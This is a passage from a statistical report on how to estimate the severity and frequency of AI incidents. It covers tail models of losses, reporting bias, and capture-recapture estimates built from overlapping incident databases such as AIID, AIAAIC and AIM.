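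Forty losses are also too few to confirm that the tail is a power law. *Sovereign Stress Avalanches and Network Amplification in Latin America* (2026), a study of government bond markets, had 40 events above its cutoff, fewer than the minimum of 50 it cites from Clauset and colleagues. A lognormal distribution fitted those events somewhat better than a power law, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.107). According to *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* (2012), estimates from samples are likely to make tails look thinner than they are, so an analyst can't treat the middle column as a cautious choice.

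### How severe are recorded AI incidents?

No published study appears to have fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to recorded AI losses. In the closest work, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies extreme-value theory to the chance of harmful outputs, and *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates an insurance market with an assumed tail, using a fixed multiplier of 12 for losses above a catastrophe threshold. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that insurers will eventually have actuarial tables for AI but that these will go out of date quickly, and proposes simulating real deployments instead.

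Severity data on AI incidents are mostly ratings. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed 1,498 AIID incidents that MIT had rated from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1 (negligible) and ten were rated 5. The ratings have a long tail of some kind, but they don't show how much worse a 5 is than a 4.

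Giudici and colleagues also ranked the kinds of harm by a Gini index, which measures how unevenly incidents are distributed across the severity levels. The formula gives 0.4619 if every incident has the same rating, even if that rating is "negligible". Environmental harm ranked first, with 0.4612, because hardly any incidents involve it. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* lists only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index doesn't mean greater severity.

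The data that Abraham and colleagues used grade severity on another scale, by impact on national security. On that scale, 44% of AIID's 75 self-driving incidents were negligible, 52% minor, 4% substantial and none severe, not even the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 or the fatal Uber crash of 2018. The researchers weighted the four grades 1, 3, 10 and 50, which gives these incidents a total severity of 180. If both crashes were originally graded minor, regrading them as severe would raise the total to 274, and the two crashes would account for more than a third of it.

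Banks have much better data, though not on AI failures specifically. Large American banks must report their operational losses, which come from fraud, system failures and other process breakdowns. McLemore and Mihov (2025), in *AI and Operational Losses*, studied 259,408 such losses at 36 banking groups from 2010 to 2018. When the share of staff with AI skills was one standard deviation higher, losses relative to assets were 24% higher, and the number of very large losses was 22% to 30% higher, depending on the definition of "very large".

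To test whether AI caused the increase, McLemore and Mihov used the fact that some banks had long recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI. Those banks found it easier to hire AI staff later, and the test still linked AI hiring to higher losses. Losses rose about a year after the hiring, and the effect didn't persist, which suggests early problems with adopting AI. The study doesn't show that AI makes the tail heavier, since very large losses grew by about the same proportion as total losses. More failures with the same ξ would produce that pattern. The data also end before banks began using large language models.

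### Losses with an infinite mean

Operational losses at banks are a worrying precedent. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports that a 2004 study by Moscadelli estimated tail exponents between 0.7 and 1.2 (ξ between 0.83 and 1.43) for eight lines of banking business. Six of the eight were below 1, two of them significantly so, and an exponent below 1 implies an infinite mean. The same review gives exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and about 0.9 for one French insurer's marine losses.

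With a tail exponent of 0.7, the typical average of 1,000 losses is about seven times the typical average of ten. An insurer with more customers would therefore typically pay more per customer, which is the opposite of how insurance normally works.

It is hard to be sure that a loss distribution has an infinite mean. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) says that infinite-mean models fit its examples better overall, but that nobody can prove a real dataset came from one. Studies of similar losses also disagree. *Incident-Specific Cyber Insurance* (2023) found that lognormal distributions, which always have finite means, fitted cyber losses best. Both kinds of model can fit most of the recorded losses well, because they differ mainly in the range with little or no data.

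Every real loss has a ceiling, because a company can't pay more than it has and no incident can destroy more than the world contains. The true mean is therefore finite, but it can depend heavily on that ceiling. In the worked example with ξ = 1.1, a ceiling of $1 billion makes the average excess over $1 million about $12 million. With a ceiling of $100 billion, it is about $27 million. If ξ is 0.5, the average is close to $3 million under either ceiling. A policy limit can cap an insurer's loss in the same way, but the victims still bear the rest.

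The upper limit on losses can also rise. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2008) found that the largest losses of identity data grew in proportion to the organisation's size raised to the power of 1.3, so an organisation ten times larger would have a largest loss about 20 times larger. If AI losses follow a similar pattern, a record dominated by small firms would be of little use for estimating how much a large firm could lose.

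### Larger losses are more likely to be reported

The formulas above describe recorded losses. If a loss of $100 million is more likely to make the news than a loss of $1 million, the recorded tail differs from the true one.

Suppose the true tail is a power law with exponent α, so that the density of losses of size x is proportional to x^(−α−1). Suppose also that the reporting probability is proportional to x^δ. The density of recorded losses is then proportional to the product:

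x^(−α−1) × x^δ = x^(−(α−δ)−1)

If true losses follow a power law with tail exponent α, and the probability of recording a loss is proportional to its size raised to the power δ, then recorded losses follow a power law with tail exponent α − δ. An analyst who ignores this bias will estimate the shape parameter ξ as 1/(α − δ) instead of 1/α, and the tail will look too heavy. For example, if δ is 0.5, a loss 100 times larger is ten times as likely to be recorded. A recorded ξ of 0.8 then corresponds to a recorded exponent of 1.25, so the true exponent is 1.75 and the true ξ is 0.57.

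A reporting probability can't rise above 1, so reporting bias stops distorting the exponent at the size where every loss is recorded. The table assumes 1,000 actual losses above $1 million, with an exponent of 1.75. The chance that a loss is recorded is 10% at $1 million, 32% at $10 million and 100% from $100 million up. The last column shows what an analyst would expect after extending the exponent of the smaller recorded losses to larger losses.

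| Losses above | True number | Expected in the record | Extended from the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1,000 | 140 | 140 |
| $10 million | 18 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| $100 million | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| $1 billion | 0.0056 | 0.0056 | 0.025 |

The record misses 86% of the losses above $1 million, yet the analyst extrapolating from it expects more than four times the true number of losses above $1 billion. Mengesha and colleagues reasonably treat recorded harm as a lower bound on total harm, but estimates of larger losses extrapolated from the record can be too high.

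One remedy is to fit the GPD only above the size at which reporting is complete. In this example, that would usually leave no losses to fit. Another is to add δ back to the recorded exponent, or equivalently to weight each loss by one over its reporting probability. Both versions require an estimate of δ. If δ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.75, a recorded ξ of 0.8 could mean a true ξ anywhere from 0.8 to 0.5, before allowing for chance.

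Comparing press-based records with complete ones could provide such an estimate. McLemore and Mihov note that databases compiled from press accounts omit substantial bank losses. One commercial database contained about 7,300 losses and another 2,426, far fewer than the regulators' quarter of a million. But the databases cover different firms and years, so the ratios between these counts aren't reporting probabilities. Reporting bias probably doesn't fully explain the heavy tails in banking losses. Giacometti, Rachev and colleagues addressed this bias in data from a large European bank and still found a tail exponent below 1 (*Heavy-tailed distributional model for operational losses*).

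The tail can also look too light if the largest events are missing. *Estimation and Inference about Tail Features with Tail Censored Data* (2020) re-examined a study of economic disasters, defined as falls in GDP of more than 10%. The original study estimated a tail exponent of about 7, but the estimate fell below 1 after allowing for missing extremes. AI records could have a similar gap if companies settled their largest claims confidentially.

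Recorded amounts are least reliable for the largest losses. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) notes that recorded losses of $1 billion or more are often rounded, and that companies may never fully pay awards of that size. A few wrong figures can then determine the estimate of ξ. The paper recommends methods that trim the largest observations or give them less weight. This protects against errors, but when the figures are right, it also discards some of the best evidence about the tail.

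Better reporting of small losses can also distort the estimate, because it lowers the share of recorded losses that are large. Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak (2025), in *Predicting hazards of climate extremes*, studied 4,055 records of losses and deaths from European floods, storms and extreme temperatures. The number of extreme losses per year stayed fairly steady, but their share of all recorded losses fell, probably in part because people reported more of the small ones. If the analyst in the worked example found 400 more losses below $1 million, ζ, the share of losses above $1 million, would halve. The 1-in-1,000 loss would then drop from $74 million to $42 million, although the risk had not changed. Counting large losses per year avoids this problem. If the 40 losses above $1 million occurred over ten years, a loss above $74 million should happen about once in 25 years, and adding small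 losses to the database would not change that estimate.

### Severity grades and mixed harms

A GPD is fitted to loss amounts, and analysts who have only severity grades may be tempted to invent the amounts. Suppose 40 incidents are graded 4 or 5, and ten of those are graded 5. If the minimum loss for grade 5 is ten times the minimum for grade 4, the tail exponent is log(40/10)/log(10) = 0.6, and the mean is infinite. If it is only twice the minimum for grade 4, the exponent is 2 and the mean is finite. The result would therefore depend on the boundaries the analyst chose. Grades are usable if the scale defines them by ranges of money or injuries, because the analyst can then fit the curve to the number of losses in each range.

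Deaths can be counted, so they don't have to be graded. Pacifici and colleagues fitted a discrete version of the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to deaths. In this version, the probability that deaths exceed the threshold by exactly z is the GPD's probability of an excess between z and z + 1. The European data included one day with 20,089 deaths. The same method would suit fatal AI incidents if there were enough of them.

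Fitting one curve to several types of harm can hide the most dangerous type. Suppose 90% of losses above $1 million are consumer scams with ξ = 0.3 and 10% are automated trading failures with ξ = 1, both with σ = $1.5 million. Trading failures would account for a third of losses above $10 million and 98% of those above $100 million. But among 40 recorded losses, only about four would be trading failures, so the scams would largely determine the fitted curve.

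The plots may not reveal the mixture. When Jessup and colleagues combined two types of simulated claims, with true thresholds of 700 and 1,000, the mean-excess plot had a clear bend at 1,000 but not at 700. Cyber insurers have the same problem. *Incident-Specific Cyber Insurance* found that losses differed significantly between types of incident, and *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) lets the GPD's parameters depend on the type of event and the company. This is the right approach in principle, but each extra parameter needs data, and in this example the most important one would be estimated from four losses.

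### Shared flaws and rising capability

One faulty model can cause many losses at once. If the 40 large losses came from ten underlying flaws and the losses from each flaw were nearly identical, the standard error of ξ would be about 0.57 instead of 0.28. An analyst can reduce this problem by treating all losses from one flaw as a single event, but must first decide which losses share a cause. Shared flaws also make insurance harder. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists independent losses and a limited maximum loss among the classic conditions for insuring a risk.

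Losses may also grow as people give AI systems more money and authority. Pacifici and colleagues let the frequency of extreme losses vary over time by multiplying the tail probability by a date-dependent factor c, while the shape ξ stays the same. In the worked example, doubling c raises the 1-in-1,000 loss from $74 million to $129 million.

A constant ξ makes sense if AI systems have the same kinds of failures more often. It is less plausible if new systems can do things that old ones couldn't. A chatbot that only answers questions and an agent that can transfer a company's funds may have quite different tails, and losses from the first could make the second look safer than it is. MIT reports that the share of toxic and malicious content incidents that were negligible has fallen each year over the past seven years. The incidents may have become worse, but volunteers may also have lost interest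 in submitting minor ones.

The most serious limitation is that a distribution fitted to past incidents can miss catastrophes whose cause hasn't yet appeared in the record. Suppose that one incident in 10,000 has such a cause and costs $100 billion. There is a 96% chance that a record of 400 incidents would include none of these. The GPD in the worked example puts the probability of a loss above $100 billion at about one in eight million, which would be too low by a factor of 800. This risk alone would add $10 million to the average loss per incident, while the fitted losses above $1 million contribute only $850,000.

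The theorem doesn't rule out such a catastrophe, because it applies only above a sufficiently high threshold, and if rare catastrophes have their own mechanism, that threshold may be far above every recorded loss. A GPD fitted to losses from scams and chatbot errors can therefore help an insurer price larger losses of the same kinds, but it isn't evidence about whether an AI system could cause a new kind of disaster.

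### Averaging over thresholds

One way to manage with so little data is to fit a model at each of several thresholds and average the results, as Jessup and colleagues do, giving more weight to the models that explain the data better. In 10,000 simulated datasets with a true threshold of 700, their method of comparing the weights gave an average estimate of 697, with a standard deviation of 17.

The average fit ordinary losses better than the single best threshold did in at least 90% of simulations, by one measure. For losses above the threshold, it fit better in only about 4%. Averaging therefore protects against a badly chosen threshold when an insurer has to model all its claims, but it does little for someone who cares mainly about extreme losses. It also can't add information to a record with 40 large losses.

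### Borrowing a tail from another field

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests starting with data from a similar system without AI. For a warehouse robot, the analyst could use the distribution of delays or costs from conventional machinery. With a small probability ε, the model replaces an outcome from this distribution with an extreme one from a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). Experts choose ε and the GPD's shape parameter ξ, and the analyst revises both as AI data arrive. Perrier demonstrates the approach on a simulated logistics business.

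A lookalike distribution is useful for planning because the analyst has to state which kind of failure they expect AI to resemble. But it takes a lot of data to correct experts' judgements. If ε, the chance of an extreme failure in a single run, is 1 in 10,000, the chance of 1,000 runs without one is 90%. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the chance is 37%. A record of 1,000 runs without an extreme failure therefore favours the lower figure by only about 2.5 to 1. It provides no information about ξ, which determines how bad the extreme failures are.

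Borrowing data from a similar field is more defensible when the analyst already has some large losses. In the worked example, the data give ξ = 0.8 with a standard error of 0.28. Bank losses might suggest a prior centred on 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Weighting each figure by the reciprocal of its variance gives a combined estimate of 0.97 and a 1-in-1,000 loss of about $134 million. If the analyst instead borrowed from a field with ξ centred on 0.5, the combined estimate would be 0.63 and the loss about $42 million. The borrowed data narrow the interval in both cases, but the two loss estimates differ by a factor of three, and the analyst can't tell from the 40 losses which field was the right one to borrow from.

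### Deriving the tail from a mechanism

Perrier has also tried to derive the tail from theory, in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In this model, an AI system has a control parameter s, which could stand for its computing power or the intensity of attacks on it. Below a critical value c, the system is stable and the loss is zero. Above c, it jumps to a new state and the loss Y may be very large. The main assumption is that for large y,

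P(Y > y) = P(s ≥ c + η(y))

where the offset η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. If this were true, developers could limit the risk of catastrophe by keeping s well below c.

The assumption oddly implies that a loss of $1 trillion would be about as likely as a loss of $1 quadrillion, because the probability of exceeding y approaches the probability of crossing c at all as the offset shrinks. To obtain a GPD tail, Perrier then uses an offset proportional to a positive power of y. This offset grows with the loss, which contradicts the original assumption.

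With a growing offset, the tail of the losses depends on the distribution of s, as Perrier acknowledges. Suppose the loss is proportional to the amount by which s exceeds c. If the probability of larger values of s falls exponentially, so does the probability of larger losses, and ξ is zero. If s has a power-law tail with exponent 1.25, the losses have the same exponent and ξ is 0.8. Estimating the loss tail with this model therefore requires knowing how heavy the tail of s is, and Perrier does not specify what s would measure in a real AI system.

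## Can the overlap between databases show how many incidents are missing?

Comparing two independently collected databases can sometimes show how many incidents are missing, which neither database can show alone. If most of the entries in one also appear in the other, both are probably fairly complete. If they have hardly any entries in common, many incidents are probably missing from both. Capture-recapture uses this overlap to estimate the total number of incidents. Ecologists have long used the method to count fish, by marking one catch and checking how many marked fish turn up in the next. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many patients a disease registry has missed, and *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites applications to cancer and tuberculosis.

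### Two lists

Suppose list A has n₁ incidents, list B has n₂, and m incidents are on both. If being on list A makes no difference to an incident's chance of being on list B, then B's share of A's incidents should be about the same as B's share of all N incidents:

m / n₁ = n₂ / N

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate uses the overlap between two databases to estimate the total number of incidents. If database A has 200 incidents, database B has 300, and 60 appear in both, then B found 30% of A's incidents. B's 300 incidents should therefore be about 30% of all incidents, which gives an estimated total of 1,000.

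| | On list B | Not on list B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On list A | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not on list A | 240 | 560 (estimated) | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The two lists contain 440 different incidents, so the estimate implies that another 560 are missing.

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it is infinite when there is no overlap. Chapman's correction reduces this problem:

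N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

In the example, it gives an estimate of 991 incidents, with a 95% interval from about 807 to 1,175. If the lists were a tenth as long, with 20 and 30 incidents and 6 in common, the estimate would be 92 and the interval 46 to 138. The lower end is only two more than the 44 incidents already on the lists.

Both formulas rely on four assumptions.

1. The population is closed, which means that both lists draw on the same set of incidents from the same period.
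2. The analyst matches entries correctly.
3. The lists are independent.
4. Every incident has the same chance of being on a given list. It is enough if this is true of one of the two lists.

The interval allows only for chance, so it can be narrow and completely wrong if an assumption fails.

### Why two lists can't reveal their own dependence

List dependence means that being on one list changes an incident's chance of being on the other. The odds ratio φ measures it:

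φ = (on both × on neither) / (only on A × only on B)

If φ is 1, the lists are independent. If φ is 3, the odds of being on list B are three times as high for incidents on list A as for the rest. Rearranging the formula gives the number on neither list, which in the example is φ × 140 × 240 / 60, or 560φ. The total is therefore

N = 440 + 560φ

With φ = 3 the total is 2,120, and with φ = 0.5 it is 720.

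The lists can't show which value of φ is right. They provide three counts (60, 140 and 240), but there are four unknowns: the total number of incidents, the two lists' chances of including an incident, and φ. For every value of φ, some total reproduces all three counts exactly. Longer lists don't help, because they make the three counts more precise without adding a fourth.

### Some incidents are easier to find

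Lists can be dependent even if their editors work separately, because the same incidents are easy for both to find. Suppose each list has a 50% chance of including each of 200 dramatic incidents and a 5% chance of including each of 1,600 obscure ones. On average, each list contains 100 dramatic and 80 obscure incidents, and the lists share 50 dramatic and 4 obscure ones. The estimated total is 180 × 180 / 54 = 600, a third of the true total of 1,800.

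An analyst who can tell dramatic incidents from obscure ones can estimate each group separately. This gives 100 × 100 / 50 = 200 dramatic incidents and 80 × 80 / 4 = 1,600 obscure ones, and both estimates are correct. But the second estimate depends on just four incidents that appear in both databases. If the databases had happened to share only two, the estimate would have been 3,200.

### Adding a third list

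A third list can measure the dependence between the first two. Suppose list C has 212 incidents, distributed as follows.

| | On A and B | Only on A | Only on B | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On list C | 6 | 14 | 24 | 168 |
| Not on list C | 54 | 126 | 216 | Unknown |

All four counts are known for incidents on list C, so the analyst can calculate the odds ratio between A and B, which is (6 × 168) / (14 × 24) = 3. If the same ratio applies to incidents that aren't on list C, the number of incidents missing from all three lists is 3 × 126 × 216 / 54 = 1,512, and the total is 2,120.

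Log-linear models extend this calculation to any number of lists. For three lists, the model is

log(expected count) = β₀ + β₁a + β₂b + β₃c + β₁₂ab + β₁₃ac + β₂₃bc

where a, b and c are 1 for incidents on the list in question and 0 for the others. Each of the last three terms describes the dependence between a pair of lists. For incidents on none of the lists, every term except β₀ disappears, so the expected number missing is e^β₀.

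The seven known counts are just enough to estimate these seven parameters. Estimating an eighth, for dependence among all three lists at once, would require a count that nobody has, so the analyst has to assume that this parameter is zero. If the odds ratio between A and B were 6 instead of 3 among the incidents missing from list C, the total would be 3,632, but the table would be the same.

Estimating all the pairwise terms also requires a lot of data. With only six incidents on all three lists, the 95% interval runs from about 1,100 to 5,200. An analyst who knows how the lists were compiled, and so has good reason to believe that C is independent of both A and B, can narrow the interval by merging A and B into one list of 440. The merged list shares 44 incidents with C, so the estimate is again 440 × 212 / 44 = 2,120, but the interval is now about 1,700 to 2,700.

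### Chao's lower bound

Chao's method uses less information about the lists and aims only for a minimum. It needs f₁, the number of incidents on exactly one list, and f₂, the number on exactly two. With t lists,

number missing ≥ [(t − 1) / t] × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

The bound follows in three steps if every list is equally thorough but incidents differ in how easy they are to find.

1. Let q be the chance that a list misses a particular incident, and o the odds that it finds it. Summing over all incidents, the expected number missing is Σqᵗ.
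2. By the binomial formula, the expected f₁ is t × Σoqᵗ, and the expected f₂ is [t(t − 1)/2] × Σo²qᵗ.
3. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that (Σoqᵗ)² can't exceed Σqᵗ × Σo²qᵗ. Replacing the sums with f₁, f₂ and the number missing gives the bound.

In the three-list example, 510 incidents are on only one list and 92 are on two. This gives a lower bound of 942 missing incidents and 1,550 incidents in total. The true total was 2,120, so the bound is correct but low. The bound can be too high if one list is much more thorough than the others, because that list contributes many incidents that no other list has.

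There is no comparable upper bound. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, notes that the total can't be identified without an assumption that the data can't test. The models below show why. Each divides incidents into a group that is easy to record and a group that is hard to record, and gives every incident in a group the same chance of being on each of three independent lists.

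| Easy group | Hard group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 512 incidents, 50% chance | 500 incidents, 20% chance | 1,012 |
| 636 incidents, 47% chance | 549 incidents, 10% chance | 1,185 |
| 673 incidents, 47% chance | 852 incidents, 5% chance | 1,525 |

Apart from rounding, all three models predict 384 incidents on one list, 240 on two and 68 on all three. No test of fit could distinguish them, although one model's total is 50% higher than another's. Adding a group of incidents that are even harder to find would raise the total further.

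### Deaths at sea and missing log entries

*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses capture-recapture to estimate how many fatal incidents and deaths are missing from the International Organization for Migration's records. The records draw on several sources, and the overlap between sources indicates how many incidents none of them reported. The paper estimates that the records include 53% to 72% of fatal incidents and 62% to 81% of deaths. The 95% intervals for the number missing are 608 to 1,390 incidents and 6,210 to 15,701 deaths.

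The records include a larger share of deaths than of incidents, so the missing incidents probably killed fewer people on average. The model therefore uses the number of deaths to sort incidents into groups with different chances of being reported. Its main weakness is that the records may not list every source that reported an incident. If staff stop looking once they have one good source, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. Nobody knows the true number of deaths, so there is no direct way to check the result.

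Theodoro tested the method by replaying the recorded work of AI agents, where the true number of actions was known. Each run had 157 to 353 actions, and the software that delivered the logs failed and restarted during the replay. In the main experiment, a 95% interval based on the two activity logs alone contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. The estimates were on average 54 actions too low because the same outages had removed entries from both logs.

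Theodoro then merged the two logs and compared the result with a record of what the agents had left behind in the system. Later actions had overwritten the results of earlier ones, so this record was also incomplete, but for a different reason than the logs. The interval now contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs (97%). Another 23 runs had technical faults, and counting all of them as failures would lower the success rate to 90%. This is good evidence that capture-recapture can work when the lists are incomplete for unrelated reasons, although it comes from a single test system.

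Theodoro also simulated losses in earlier logs. When the losses were a fifth higher for actions that the third record couldn't capture, the share of intervals containing the true value fell from about 95% to 19%. The intervals were barely wider than before, so an analyst would have had no warning.

### Three databases that depend on the news

No published study appears to have used capture-recapture to estimate the number of AI incidents. Theodoro's work on logs is the closest. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent".

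The largest obstacle is that the three main databases draw on similar sources. Richards and colleagues note that AIID and AIAAIC rely primarily on news and trade media, and that AIM uses only news. Mengesha and colleagues think AIID and AIM probably have "substantially overlapping" sources. An incident reported in a major newspaper can easily enter all three databases, while one that no journalist hears about will probably enter none. The lists are therefore positively dependent, and the estimated total will be too low.

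Some entries also pass directly from one database to another. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of AIID's incidents, about 4% of the total at that time. Even a few copies can lower the estimate. In the first example, suppose that 25 of the 60 shared incidents had reached list B only because someone copied them from list A. Without the copies, list B would have had 275 incidents and shared 35 with list A, and the estimate would have been 1,571 instead of 1,000.

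*SoK* (May, Krüger and Leich, 2024) provides some of the little published evidence on how much the databases overlap. In January 2024, they combined AIAAIC and AIID with two smaller collections, one of security weaknesses and one that maps incidents by location. They kept 648 records on safety or security, and removing duplicates left 442.

These two numbers aren't enough for an estimate, because Chao's formula requires the number of incidents in exactly two databases. If no incident was in more than two, then 206 were in two and 236 in one, and the formula gives a total of about 540. If 60 incidents were in three databases, then 86 would be in two and 296 in one, and the total would rise to about 820. AIAAIC was also much larger than the other collections, so neither figure is a safe minimum.

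May and colleagues add that most entries in the other databases are also in AIAAIC. Suppose "most" means 80% for AIID. The Lincoln-Petersen formula would then imply that AIAAIC, with 1,294 entries at the time, already contained 80% of all AI incidents, and that only about 1,600 had ever occurred. It is much more likely that both databases recorded the same well-publicised cases.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) has the largest merged dataset, which combines AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026. AIID and AIAAIC together account for 2,872 incidents, and the other 6,129 are only in AIM. The paper doesn't report how many of the 2,872 are also in AIM, and the estimate of missing incidents depends on that number.

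| Shared with AIM | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 500 | 38,100 |
| 1,000 | 20,500 |
| 2,000 | 11,700 |

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also doesn't report how many incidents the databases share. Its 1,331 deduplicated incidents involving children consist of 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. Both teams wanted a clean dataset, so they had no need to report the overlaps, but capture-recapture requires the number of incidents found in each combination of databases.

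### Matching entries

A missed match makes the estimated total too high, because it turns one shared incident into two separate ones. If the analyst in the first example recognised only 40 of the 60 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. False matches have the opposite effect, and 20 of them would lower the estimate to 750.

Incidents are hard to match across AI incident databases because the databases have no common identifier. Agarwal and Nene found only six fields that AIID and AIAAIC share: each database's own ID, the title, the description, the date, the deployer and the developer. The date is less useful for matching because a database may list an incident under a date long after the harm began. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the median gap was 117 days, and for a quarter it was more than 485 days.

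Allmendinger and colleagues first joined records that cited the same article or the same AIID number. They then grouped similarly worded records dated within 45 days of each other and used a language model to identify which ones described the same incident. They instructed the model to keep records apart when a match was uncertain, reasoning that a missed match only leaves a duplicate, while a wrong one removes an incident from the dataset. This rule is sensible for building a dataset, but it would bias a capture-recapture estimate upwards.

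In Theodoro's experiments, about 95% of intervals contained the true total in both settings when the program matched log entries by exact identifiers. When it matched them by what the action had done, the figure fell to 89% in one setting and 40% in the other, because it paired different actions that had the same effect. Two voice-cloning scams in the same week could be mistaken for one incident in the same way.

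Duplicates within one database also raise the estimate, and AIM is prone to them because OECD gathers articles on an event for only four days. If list B in the first example contained 450 entries for its 300 incidents, and the analyst didn't notice, the estimate would be 200 × 450 / 60 = 1,500.

The search for chatbots and self-harm described earlier has all these problems. AIID's 12 matching entries for 2025 included only six individual cases, and AIM's 77 included only three. Mengesha and colleagues don't say how many cases appear in both databases, so the table applies Chapman's formula to each possible overlap.

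| Cases in common | Using all entries (12 and 77) | Using individual cases (6 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,013 | 27 |
| 1 | 506 | 13 |
| 2 | 337 | 8 |
| 3 | 253 | 6 |

Cleaning the data lowers the estimate by a factor of about 40. The cleaned estimate still ranges from 6 to 27, depending on whether the databases share three cases or none. With three shared cases, the formula implies that AIID contains every case, but it is more likely that both databases include the suicides that made national news.

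### Different scopes and unrecordable harms

If one database accepts events that another excludes, their overlap will be small even if both are complete. Suppose that list A's editors would reject 100 of list B's 300 incidents as the wrong kind. Excluding those 100 lowers the estimate from 1,000 to 200 × 200 / 60 = 667 for the shared scope.

AI databases differ in scope by much more than this. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched for incidents involving workers. AIM had 600 for the United States between January 2023 and August 2024, while AIID had 57 for all countries and years. But AIM had marked 35% of its 600 as future threats, and Ledford had excluded speculative harms when searching AIID. To compare the two, an analyst would have to remove the threats, which leaves about 390, and then limit AIID's cases to the same country and months. In *A Closer Look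 at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by leaving AIM out of their dataset of 499 incidents, partly because AIM defines incidents more broadly.

Even with perfect matching and identical scopes, capture-recapture can estimate only the number of incidents that had some chance of being listed. Li and colleagues point out that AIID and AIAAIC define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months or years are unlikely to appear in either. A credit-scoring model that rejects thousands of people without drawing attention would add nothing to the estimated total. Nearly all of the estimated 4 million conversations in which chatbots responded badly to suicidal users in 2025 would also be left out, because no journalist could have known about them.

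Shared news sources and harms that no database can record make the estimate too low, while missed matches, duplicates and differences in scope make it too high. These errors could cancel out, but only by chance. In the first example with φ = 3, the true total is 2,120. An analyst who ignored the dependence and missed 32 of the 60 matches would estimate 2,143.

### Better pairs of lists

A more promising approach is to pair a news-based database with a list compiled for another purpose, such as insurance claims, which people file to recover money whether or not a journalist is interested. The analyst would have to restrict both lists to insured systems and the kinds of harm that the policies cover. The lists would still be somewhat dependent, because a news story may prompt victims to claim, which makes φ greater than 1, and a confidential settlement may keep a claim out of the news, which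 makes φ less than 1. The analyst could at least discuss these specific causes and report the total for several values of φ.

Other pairs of databases could work for particular harms. An analyst could compare police reports with refund requests to banks for voice-cloning scams, or hospital safety reports with malpractice claims for medical AI. In both cases, the analyst would need to know whether AI was involved, and victims and hospitals often can't tell. Privacy rules would also make it hard to match individual cases.

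For self-driving cars, news reports could help check how complete the official records are. Suppose AIID contained 40 collisions that companies had to report to California's DMV, and 36 of them were in the DMV's file. This would suggest that the file is 90% complete, so its 793 collisions would imply about 881 in total. The estimate might be slightly low, since a company is least likely to omit a crash that newspapers have already covered. But even a moderate φ would change the estimate little when one list is nearly complete, because few incidents are missing from it. In this example, φ = 3 would raise the total only to about 1,049.

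Independent lists are scarce for most other AI systems. The AI Incident Database's founders expected companies and governments to collect and share their own incident data, but according to the database, this hasn't happened as they had hoped after eight years. Allmendinger and colleagues found that, in the securities filings they studied, companies had reported fewer than 2% of incidents, so those filings would share too few cases with the news to be useful. An analyst can be sure that two lists are independent only by drawing one of them at random, as in an audit.

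## How else can underreporting be measured or bounded?

An audit measures the reporting probability directly. The analyst chooses a domain small enough to examine completely, finds every failure in it and counts how many also appear in the public database. For example, auditors could identify harmful errors from the logs, complaints and medical records of a few hospitals that use AI, then check whether each one appears in AIID. If an audit isn't possible, the analyst can still calculate how wrong the record could be.

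### Why one multiplier misleads

Suppose the audit of the hospitals gives these results.

| | Failures found | Also in the database | Reporting probability | Failures per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor harm | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 100 |
| Serious injury | 100 | 20 | 20% | 5 |
| Death | 10 | 8 | 80% | 1.25 |
| All | 1,110 | 38 | 3.4% | 29 |

For a national record of 480 entries, the next table compares multiplying every count by 29 with using a separate multiplier for each severity.

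| | Entries | Separate multipliers | Single multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor harm | 300 | 30,000 | 8,800 |
| Serious injury | 100 | 500 | 2,900 |
| Death | 80 | 100 | 2,300 |
| All | 480 | 30,600 | 14,000 |

The single multiplier gives less than half the true number of failures and 23 times the true number of deaths. If the national record had the same mix of severities as the audit, the estimate of total failures would be right, but the estimate of deaths would still be 23 times too high.

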